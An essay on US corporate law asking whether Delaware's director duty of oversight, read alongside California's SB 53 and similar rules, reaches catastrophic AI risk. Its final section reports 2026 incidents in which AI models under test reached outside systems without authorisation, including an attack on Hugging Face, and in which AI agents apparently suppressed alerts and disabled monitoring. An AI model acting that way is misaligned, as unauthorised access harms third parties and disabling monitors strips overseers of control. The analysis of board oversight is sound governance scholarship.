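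Measure 8.2 may be more useful to directors than a right to sign the document. It calls for the people with these responsibilities to have appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. Directors who depend on executives to explain a threshold for biological weapons could use it to ask for their own technical advisers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, involves directors more explicitly. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As at OpenAI, a safety committee doesn't guarantee directors a vote on changes to the framework. The committee could have the power to reject changes, or it could only receive a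 briefing every few months.

| Instrument | Approval of the framework | Oversight | Reporting to the board | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No approver named | "Internal governance practices" of the developer's choice | Certain employees' safety reports and the company's responses, at least quarterly | Up to $1 million per violation; only the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No board vote among the duties Wiley lists | Same wording as California | No report to directors among the duties Wiley lists | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; no private suits |
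| Illinois's SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | No approver in LegiScan's description of the framework duty | Internal governance, plus an annual independent audit | No report to directors in LegiScan's description of the framework duty | Enforcement by two state authorities; no private suits |
| EU Code of Practice | No approver in the Future of Life Institute's summary of Measures 8.1 and 8.2 | The company must assign oversight of systemic risk | Access to information for those responsible for oversight | The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
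| White House accord | Depends on the committee's powers | A board committee and an external auditor | Depends on the committee's powers | No legal penalty |

### Two documents at each company

Anthropic's board votes on the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company relies on a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. When Anthropic published that framework in December 2025, it explained that it would use the framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". In a footnote to the current version of the policy, Anthropic states that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks".

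The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sorts models into capability tiers and describes how Anthropic protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Responsible Scaling Policy identifies who approves the framework, though the board may well vote on it too.

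OpenAI divides its rules in a similar way. The Frontier Governance Framework is its framework for SB 53 and, in Europe, the public summary of its Safety & Security Framework. The Preparedness Framework is separate and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The board doesn't have to vote on either public framework, so the split matters more for which safety promises the law can enforce.

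OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly promises a halt to development for models at the Critical cybersecurity level. The Frontier Governance Framework describes a similar top level but contains no explicit halt. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it allows continued development where the risk is acceptable. California's attorney general could argue that this implies a halt where the risk is unacceptable, but if SB 53 covered the Preparedness Framework, a case based on its explicit promise would be much simpler.

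There are reasonable arguments for having two documents. Anthropic wants its scaling policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important, and it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53's definition includes much smaller disasters. A single document that met every legal definition would be longer and harder for directors to follow. Companies might also promise less if they could be fined for breaking any promise, so a voluntary policy can be more ambitious.

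But with the split, the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board's approval only for amendments to that policy, and California can enforce only the compliance framework under SB 53. A rule on stopping training would have to be in both documents for SB 53 to require Anthropic to follow it and for the scaling policy to give the board a vote on the ninety-day amendment.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law does require a company to publish material changes to its framework, with a justification. But the company can still weaken its safeguards, as long as the framework covers what the statute requires.

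SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy, because its ban on false statements covers anything a frontier developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic announced that its board had approved an amendment when no vote had taken place, the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading. The ban would be harder to apply to a promise that the company made sincerely and later broke.

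Anthropic could add the scaling policy's clause requiring board approval to its compliance framework, if it hasn't already done so. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the board skipped the vote. If Anthropic used the same framework in Illinois, independent auditors could check from 2028 whether the directors had voted.

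## What does Delaware's duty of oversight require of directors?

The duty of oversight requires only a good-faith effort, and directors breach it only if they know they are failing to perform it. Directors do not necessarily breach it when a reporting system works badly or when they respond too slowly to a warning.

Judges developed this duty case by case, so the cases are the best guide to how much effort is enough. Most were decided on a motion to dismiss in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for corporate disputes. At that stage, a judge assumes that the stockholders' specific allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. If the claim survives, the stockholders still have to prove it, but they can gather evidence, and the directors have a strong reason to settle.

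### The two forms of breach

The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the company promised better compliance and the directors paid nothing. He wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, though he called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

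Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, and stockholders sued its directors. The court held that directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up any system of reporting or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. AmSouth's directors won because they had a reasonable system, even though it missed the transactions.

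Both forms of breach require bad faith, which means the directors must know that they are not doing their job. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a ruling on the latest claims against Boeing's directors, Zurn (2026) explained that gross negligence isn't enough, even though Delaware's corporate cases treat it as close to recklessness.

Exculpation doesn't cover bad faith, so it can't protect directors from an oversight claim. This has limited effect, because directors who were merely careless in their oversight wouldn't be liable anyway.

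Courts often consider a related claim alongside these two, against directors who knowingly approve a plan to profit by breaking the law. In *Conceptualizing Caremark*, Shapira (2025) notes that this isn't strictly a failure of oversight, because the directors have made a decision. The leading example is a 2011 ruling on Massey, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly dominated the board and flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. An AI developer's directors could face a similar claim if they approved a launch date knowing that the company could meet it only by violating a safety statute.

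### Blue Bell and Boeing: no safety reports to the board

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015, the bacterium listeria spread through its plants and into its products, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted the existing stockholders, one of whom sued.

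Managers had received warnings for years. In 2009, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons at the Texas plant, and in 2010 they found another drip there. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive results from the Oklahoma plant twice in the ten days before the board met on 29 January 2014, but the minutes do not mention them. That September, an executive told the directors that a recent sanitation audit "went well". The board first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a limited recall began.

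The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked, not about whether they existed. The Supreme Court reversed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) pointed out that the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass key safety reports to the directors.

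Blue Bell had to follow food-safety regulations, and inspectors visited its plants. But the court held that nominal compliance didn't show that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. An AI developer's directors would face the same problem if they assumed that a published framework and a competent safety team were enough.

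A fairly modest oversight system might have defeated the claim, because Strine concluded that the board had made no effort at all. Delaware gives directors wide discretion to design a system that suits their business, but they have to make some effort to cover mission-critical risks. For a company that sells only ice cream, contamination is plainly one of those risks.

Boeing is a much larger company with many products, but its directors faced a similar claim. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2021, Zurn allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that stockholders had adequately alleged both forms of breach, namely that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the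 first crash and that it ignored red flags between the two crashes. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

The parties settled that November for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, require regular safety reports to the directors, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the roles of chief executive and chair. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) describes the settlement as one of the largest ever in a derivative suit.

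Boeing itself received the $237.5 million, about a tenth of the criminal penalties and compensation it had agreed with the Department of Justice to pay earlier that year. The changes to the board may have mattered more than the money, and a second accident soon tested them.

### Clovis: a warning the directors ignored

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market in 2014. Its best hope was a lung-cancer drug called Roci, and AstraZeneca was racing to win approval for a competing drug. The main measure of success in Roci's trial was the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Under the protocol, a patient counted only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage.

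The stockholders alleged that Clovis's managers were counting unconfirmed results too, and that the directors could see this from their board papers. In June 2014, managers gave the board a response rate of 58% and said it would improve as patients had their second and third scans. A later slide compared Roci's rate, labelled as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed results, with a confirmed rate for AstraZeneca's drug. Clovis kept publishing the higher figures and raised $287 million from investors. A later settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission put the confirmed rate at 40%.

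*In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) rejected the claim that Clovis had no reporting system, because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors reviewed the clinical trial in detail at every meeting. But Slights let the plaintiffs proceed with their claim that the directors had ignored red flags. The directors included experts in the field and had spent hours discussing the drug, so he thought it reasonable to infer that they understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed results.

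The directors' expertise therefore made them easier to sue. So early in the case, Slights declined to apply the statutory protection for directors who rely on their officers in good faith. The labels on the slides and the pressure to keep up with AstraZeneca could have made it unreasonable for the directors to trust the managers' figures.

Clovis had chosen the protocol itself, but after agreeing to it, the company had to follow it for the FDA to approve the drug. An AI developer that writes its own framework under California's SB 53 is in a somewhat similar position.

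Slights also warned that the stockholders might struggle to prove that the directors' inaction had caused the company's losses. Roci seemed to be less effective than Clovis had hoped, and better oversight wouldn't have changed that.

### McDonald's and Teligent: officers owe the duty too

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The suit was over sexual misconduct at McDonald's, and the ruling concerned the company's former head of human resources. An officer's duty usually covers only their own area of responsibility. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty would presumably include compliance with the scaling policy.

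The court dismissed the claim against McDonald's directors that March because they had responded when they learned of the problem. It presumed that directors choose their response to a red flag loyally and in good faith. The business judgment rule protects that choice unless stockholders rebut the presumption.

In September 2025, the court allowed oversight claims against two former directors and two former officers of Teligent, a generic drug maker that had filed for bankruptcy. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025), in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*, note that an administrator appointed under the bankruptcy plan, not a stockholder, brought the claims.

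The administrator also argued that the defendants had breached their duty of care, but the court dismissed that claim because the allegations were really about oversight. Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* emphasises that even an officer isn't liable for grossly negligent oversight. A chief executive might therefore be liable for a grossly negligent decision to loosen a safety framework, but not for a grossly negligent failure to notice that staff were ignoring it.

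### TransUnion and the second Boeing case

TransUnion, a credit bureau, agreed to a consent order with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017. The regulator later sued TransUnion for failing to comply, and a stockholder sued its directors. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Transunion Deriv. S'holder Litigation*, the alleged failures included delays and disagreements about the size of a disclaimer's font and the position of a checkbox. In October 2024, the court dismissed the stockholder's claim, reasoning that imperfect compliance isn't bad faith.

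The directors had received frequent updates from several committees on the company's efforts to comply, according to McCarter & English's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Derivative Shareholder Lawsuit*. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024) highlights the court's view that steps toward compliance count against a finding of bad faith even if they are "inadequate, delayed or misguided". This generous standard credits a board for starting to fix a problem and leaves it to the regulator to see that the company finishes.

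Boeing's directors returned to court after an accident on 5 January 2024. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and failed to replace the four bolts that held it. They kept no record of removing the bolts, and nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs.

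Three months before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability. The stockholders argued that a company that fails again after promising reforms should face stiffer treatment.

But the board's oversight had changed a lot since the crashes. The directors discussed safety at every meeting, and the new Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on recent incidents, debris left in aircraft, and repairs to earlier defects. The stockholders obtained many of these reports and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the warnings in them.

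On 13 August 2026, Zurn dismissed the suit. She objected to the stockholders treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, and called the warnings "yellow flags". Many concerned ordinary business problems, such as inexperienced workers and late parts. Others concerned possible legal violations, but the stockholders hadn't connected them to the accident. They hadn't shown, for example, that poor control of tools had anything to do with the missing bolts.

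The stockholders also pointed to notices of investigations and corrective action that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent Boeing. The directors knew the company had received them, and the agency had repeatedly raised Boeing's policy on removing parts. But the stockholders couldn't show that the directors knew what the notices were about, so Zurn didn't treat them as red flags.

Zurn's ruling on "stamping" is harder to accept. Workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that they completed it correctly, and Boeing had listed improper stamping as a compliance risk. A 2023 report to directors stated that the rate of improper stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that the company's efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn found no red flag because managers had studied the causes, trained staff and kept working on the problem. Under this reasoning, a safety-related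 legal problem can go a long time without improving and still not be a red flag, provided that managers keep trying to fix it.

Finally, the stockholders argued that the directors had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. Zurn rejected this too, partly because Boeing had postponed its targets when problems arose. It had planned to build 38 of the aircraft a month by the end of 2022, but moved the date to the middle of 2023.

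### Why most claims fail

| Company and year of ruling | What reached the directors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell, 2019 | Almost nothing about food safety | Claim survived |
| Clovis, 2019 | Slides showing that managers were counting unconfirmed results | Claim survived, but only for ignored red flags |
| Boeing, 2021 | Allegedly, no regular safety reports before the first crash, then red flags that the board ignored | Claims against directors survived; settled for $237.5 million |
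| McDonald's, 2023 | Reports of sexual misconduct, to which the directors responded | Claim against directors dismissed |
| TransUnion, 2024 | Frequent updates on efforts to comply with a consent order | Claim dismissed |
| Boeing, 2026 | Safety reports at every meeting, with managers' plans to fix the problems | Claim dismissed |

Before stockholders can question directors under oath, they have to use specific facts to show what the directors knew. These facts usually come from minutes and board papers obtained through a books-and-records demand. Directors rarely admit bad faith in these papers. Shapira quotes a Delaware court's observation, in a case against Walmart's directors, that "sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions".

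Board papers are also more likely to help directors than to hurt them. Managers who report a problem usually include a plan to fix it on the same slide, and a judge can treat that plan as evidence of good faith. Ervine suggests that a well-documented process may even deter stockholders' lawyers from suing.

A warning must also be closely related to the harm that followed, and it must usually concern a violation of law rather than an ordinary business risk. A stockholder who proves that the directors knew of serious problems at the company can therefore still lose if a slightly different problem caused the harm.

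In her 2026 opinion, Zurn cited failed oversight claims against the boards of Capital One, Marriott, MetLife, Walgreens and Corcept Therapeutics, among others. These citations don't show how often such claims are dismissed, because a judge who is dismissing a claim will naturally cite other dismissals. Even an exact dismissal rate would be hard to interpret, because it would leave out the suits that lawyers decided not to bring after reading the board minutes, and because a claim that survives may still be weak.

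The trend is also disputed. Shapira describes courts routinely dismissing oversight claims, then several years in which more claims succeeded. He wrote before the second Boeing ruling, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* treats as a step back from that trend. The rulings may differ simply because the facts did. Boeing's directors lost the first motion, when they allegedly had no system for monitoring safety, and won the second, when they had an elaborate one.

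The Blue Bell, Clovis and first Boeing claims all involved a heavily regulated industry and a product or risk central to the business. The evidence was also simple. Either the minutes contained nothing about safety, or a slide showed managers breaking a rule and nobody objected. No judge in these cases had to decide whether a serious attempt at oversight had been good enough.

Suppose executives at the invented AI developer let training continue before the outside testers have approved the safeguards, without first amending the rule against it. If the directors never arranged to receive reports on whether the company follows its framework, their position is much like that of Blue Bell's directors. If a slide shows that training ran for forty days without the testers' approval and nobody asks why, they are closer to Clovis's directors. But if the slide rates "testing delays" yellow and includes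 a plan to hire more testers, they are more like Boeing's directors in 2026, and they would probably win even if the plan was failing. This assumes that the duty covers the risk, which depends partly on whether the rule has legal force.

### A discipline on boards, or a source of paperwork?

Shapira makes the best case for the duty. He argues that directors have strong incentives to stay ignorant of decisions that put profit above all else, because it is hard to blame them for what they never heard. The threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to ask about such decisions. It can also benefit people who own no shares, since the risks in oversight cases include unsafe aircraft and privacy violations.

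The opposing view is that these suits mostly punish companies a second time for problems they have already addressed. Walgreens used to dispense at least five insulin pens at a time, even when a prescription called for fewer. After it settled a whistleblower's case and changed the practice, stockholders sued its directors. The court dismissed the suit and warned that such claims can do more harm than good, according to Hogan Lovells' *Clem v. Skinner*.

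The duty leads boards to document their oversight. Ervine quotes the law firm Wachtell Lipton's advice that a good-faith effort to monitor risks, "appropriately documented", remains a defence against liability. MoFo's *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* recommends regular reports on AI, clear responsibility for its risks, and minutes showing that directors asked questions. This advice is sensible, but law firms have some reason to make the duty sound more frightening than it is. MoFo also cites TransUnion as a warning to boards that fail to follow up on problems, without mentioning that TransUnion's directors won.

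Settlements can also leave unanswered what directors knew and whether they acted in bad faith. Meta's directors, including Mark Zuckerberg, went to trial in July 2025 over Facebook's violations of users' privacy but settled on the second day. A full trial would have been a rare chance to answer those questions about the board of a large technology company.

Boeing is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the duty. After the first settlement, its directors were better informed and quicker to act. The safety committee met within a day of the door-plug accident, and some of its members were due to join an inspection of the factory less than two weeks later. Blue Bell's directors, by contrast, went through years of failed inspections without discussing them.

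But better information didn't prevent the accident. An FAA audit afterwards identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing, and the Department of Justice concluded that the company had breached its 2021 agreement. Directors can't check bolts themselves, so one accident is weak evidence of the quality of their oversight. The stamping reports are better evidence, because the directors had the information and the problem still didn't improve.

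The second Boeing ruling may give directors a reason not to ask some questions. The FAA's notices didn't count as red flags because the stockholders couldn't show that the directors knew what the notices were about. A director who had asked would have known more and been easier to sue, as Clovis's directors were. A board could still face a claim like the one against Blue Bell if it never asked about safety, but once it has a reporting system, it can leave an awkward question unasked at little legal risk.

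## Is catastrophic AI risk the kind of risk the duty covers?

Delaware's duty of oversight probably covers catastrophic AI risk when a developer breaks a law that limits the risk. If the developer takes too much risk but breaks no law, its directors are probably safe from an oversight claim, even if the results are terrible. No court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about AI safety, so both judgments are based on cases about other subjects, such as mortgages, hotel reservations and aircraft.

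### Courts leave business risk to directors

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on investments tied to subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit. Its stockholders sued the directors for ignoring public warnings about the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler of the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because the warnings showed that the market was getting worse, not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. Companies make money by taking risks, and a judge looking back at a large loss can't easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. Chandler held that the duty of oversight doesn't make directors liable for failing to predict the future.

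An AI developer's directors could defend themselves in the same way. Suppose they approve the training of a more capable model because competitors are training one and managers think the safeguards will probably hold. If the safeguards fail, the directors could argue that they took a business risk that turned out badly. Outsiders might consider the risk outrageous, but the mortgage crisis also hurt many people outside the banks, and that harm didn't help Citigroup's stockholders in their suit against the directors.

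Cybersecurity is a closer comparison. Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since before the purchase. It first estimated that the breach affected up to 500 million guests. Vice Chancellor Lori Will recognised that cybersecurity had become a serious risk across business, but she dismissed the stockholders' suit in 2021 because Marriott's directors had received regular reports on the risk and the stockholders hadn't shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. Some of the warnings concerned the payment-card industry's security standards. Those standards are private rules, much like a voluntary AI safety framework, and a company can fall short of them without breaking the law.

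A board can do a bad job of monitoring a mission-critical risk without breaching its duty of oversight. In 2020, SolarWinds, which makes network management software, learned that attackers had used its product to get into the systems of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The committee responsible for cybersecurity had allegedly not reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a company and thought the reporting was poor, but he dismissed the claim in 2022, and Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed.

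Lawyers read the SolarWinds ruling slightly differently. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for corporate directors by Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier, interprets it to mean that a failure to oversee business risk supports a claim only if it violates positive law. Stanford Law School's article treats the bad-faith disregard of red flags as an alternative to a legal violation. The difference matters if directors ignore convincing evidence that a model is dangerous but the company breaks no law. Neither Chandler nor Glasscock completely ruled out liability in an extreme case of this kind, but it would be risky for a stockholder to rely on that.

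### The duty protects the company, not the public

A catastrophe mostly hurts people outside the company that caused it, but an oversight claim belongs to the company and compensates it. The suit against Blue Bell's directors, for instance, sought to recover the ice-cream maker's losses and did nothing directly for the families of the people who died.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta stockholder James McRitchie tried to widen the duty. Like most investors, he also owned shares in many other companies. He argued that Meta's directors had pursued the company's profits at the expense of the wider economy, and so had harmed its stockholders' other investments. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, not as owners of their other holdings.

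Suppose a pension fund owns shares in an AI developer and in a hundred other companies. One of the developer's models disrupts power supplies, which costs the other companies $10 billion and the developer $50 million. Under Laster's ruling, the developer's directors owe the fund nothing for its share of the $10 billion. The fund could seek the $50 million in a derivative suit, but any money recovered would go to the developer.

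Directors' liability can therefore be far smaller than the harm. If nobody can prove that the developer was at fault, it might pay its victims little and lose little itself. Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company must also balance other people's interests, but that duty comes from a separate statute.

However, directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, so a law that protects the public can restrict them even though they owe the public nothing under the duty of oversight.

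### How a broken promise could become a broken law

The best argument for applying the duty to catastrophic AI risk relies on California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It has five premises:

1. Severe harm from its models is a mission-critical risk for a frontier developer, so its directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor it.
2. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its published framework for managing that risk.
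3. A developer that departs from its framework therefore violates positive law, not just its own policy.
4. The directors knew about the departure and did nothing, or knew that they had no system for hearing about one.
5. The departure harmed the company.

If all five hold, the claim looks much like the ones that succeeded against the boards of Blue Bell and Clovis.

Catastrophic AI risk seems mission-critical for a company that mainly sells access to frontier models, since it is hard to see what would be more central to its business. OpenAI in particular would struggle to call the subject peripheral because it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. California's attorney general has used those warnings against it, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

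Judges may not extend the idea beyond physical products. Stanford's article notes that *Marchand*, the Blue Bell case, involved immediate physical danger and an established regulator, and that Delaware courts haven't automatically applied its reasoning to software. But the first Boeing case did involve software. Stockholders alleged that poor oversight of the 737 MAX's software contributed to the two crashes, as Eichenberger and colleagues note. Although Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general, the court found that the board lacked a system specifically for aircraft safety.

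Google and Meta could argue that AI safety is less central to them because they have other large businesses. Stanford Law School's article argues the opposite about AI systems that improve their own successors, because a failure in one system can spread to every product line that depends on it. This seems right for a company that puts one model into its search engine, e-mail service and phones, but less convincing for a company whose model is a side project.

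SB 53 makes a developer keep its promises only if they are in the framework it uses to comply with the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses internally. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for SB 53, mostly covers models that it releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who monitor OpenAI's restructuring. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. A stockholder might therefore find that the only promise OpenAI broke was in the Preparedness Framework, which California can't enforce.

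The wording also matters, because a company can't really break a promise that it "may" do something. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

The most important step is showing that a breach of the framework is a breach of positive law, and the text of the statute supports this. The duty to comply distinguishes the framework from the payment-card standards in the Marriott case and from the voluntary AI risk guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It makes no difference that the law is Californian, because a Delaware company has to obey the law wherever it operates. The Clovis ruling also offers some support, because it involved a drug-trial protocol that the company had chosen itself.

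A judge could still be unpersuaded by a claim that the company breached its framework. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, directors can honestly believe that the company has complied. Some breaches will be trivial, like the misplaced checkbox in the TransUnion case. Stanford's article advises plaintiffs to treat SB 53 as "one factor in a particularized factual record", not as an independent basis for liability. That advice mainly concerns a failure to send the state its risk summaries. Deliberately ignoring a framework's main safeguard would be more serious, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

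Most claims would probably fail on the question of what the directors knew. Stanford's article compares a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 with a board that heard about its obligations and ignored them, and concludes that only the second has a bad-faith problem. That conclusion may be too generous to the first board. If its members had also made no effort to learn about safety, they would resemble Blue Bell's directors.

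The article also suggests that building a powerful AI system without monitoring it could prove bad faith, because monitoring is expensive and skipping it is a deliberate choice to save money. OpenAI's estimate of how much computing power monitoring takes makes this plausible. But the argument is stronger against the managers who made the choice than against directors who never heard about it. SB 53's quarterly whistleblower updates may help a little, because they would leave a written record of what the directors received.

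**Was the company harmed?** SB 53's penalties alone would make a weak case. The maximum of $1 million per violation is far less than Boeing recovered in its settlement. Delaware law doesn't set a minimum loss, so a single penalty could in theory support a claim, but few lawyers would spend years on a difficult case to recover $1 million for the company, especially if their fee depended on the result.

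The larger losses would come from the consequences of a breach, such as lost customers, private lawsuits, legal fees or a long pause in training. A stockholder could claim these too, but would have to connect them to the breach that the directors ignored. If a developer failed to update its framework on time and its model later broke into a hospital's network, the late update would probably be unrelated to the hospital's losses.

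Low penalties could also tempt directors to break the law knowingly, as Massey's directors allegedly did. If delaying a release would cost a developer $30 million a week, a $1 million penalty looks cheap. Breaking the law for that reason would be bad faith, but if the release makes money and nothing goes wrong, it would be hard to show what the company had lost.

These tests narrow the argument considerably. Suppose the directors of the hypothetical developer saw on a slide that training had continued without the testers' approval, and said nothing. If only a voluntary policy prohibited this, the directors can cite Marriott in their defense. If the SB 53 framework prohibited it, they face a serious claim. But if the executives had amended the framework to allow this before training continued, the argument based on SB 53 fails, however dangerous the extra training was.

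### What the boards knew in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had reached outside systems without authorisation. Security incidents like these make good red flags because they are specific and hard to misunderstand. An AI developer also builds, trains and tests the model that does the damage, so it looks more like Boeing, whose own product failed, than like Marriott or SolarWinds, which were attacked by outside criminals.

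Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI's staff, not its directors. An internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the internet, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models' activity crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

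The company later accepted that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But directors aren't treated as knowing what employees knew, and nothing public shows that anyone told the board or its Safety and Security Committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures.

By late July, OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to a company spokesperson quoted in Shah (2026), *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. OpenAI hasn't said what this oversight involved or whether the committee ordered any of the changes that followed.

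The committee has used its powers at other times. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its questions had delayed other models and that the company hadn't resisted. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, published around the release of its o1 model, OpenAI also promised to give the committee regular reports on current and future models and the full board periodic briefings. If OpenAI kept this promise, a claim that its directors had no reporting system at all would probably fail.

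A claim about red flags before 21 July would need evidence that the warnings reached the directors. The second Boeing ruling, in which the court discounted regulators' notices for lack of such evidence, would be a serious obstacle. OpenAI's officers might be more exposed to liability than the directors, because they were closer to the warnings and owe the same duty within their own areas.

After 21 July, the directors could hardly claim ignorance. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site. Official demands like these can be powerful evidence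 that a board was warned. In a 2020 case, the court let a claim proceed against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, who had allegedly ignored warnings that included a Department of Justice subpoena.

But OpenAI responded by pausing some training, monitoring its models more closely and publishing a technical report on the incident. In September, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. After the TransUnion ruling, steps like these count in the directors' favour, so a claim that the board did nothing after July would probably fail on the public evidence.

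The best argument against OpenAI's directors would be that their committee can't do its job. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consists of part-time directors. The Court of Chancery has held that having a committee is not enough of a defence. In a 2020 case about Kandi Technologies, an electric vehicle parts maker, the audit committee had received warnings about the company's accounts for years without acting properly on them, and the court let the claim proceed. To use that case against OpenAI, stockholders would need evidence of a similar pattern, and a shortage of staff doesn't prove one.

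It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but a claim for the operating company's losses would be against that company's directors. Kolter and Christiano don't sit on the operating company's board, though both have observer roles. By the Report Card's count, however, the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. A court would probably find that those nine still knew, as directors of the operating company, what they had heard at the Foundation's meetings.

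Later warnings may matter more than those from the spring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Pierluigi Matera, argues that signs of a failing monitoring system are a distinct kind of red flag. Directors aren't liable merely because a system missed something, but if they learn that it is missing things and keep relying on it, a court may infer that they consciously ignored the problem. Matera was writing about AI that companies use to monitor themselves, but his point applies even more directly to a company whose models can switch the monitoring off. OpenAI has not made public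 what its directors did about the report.

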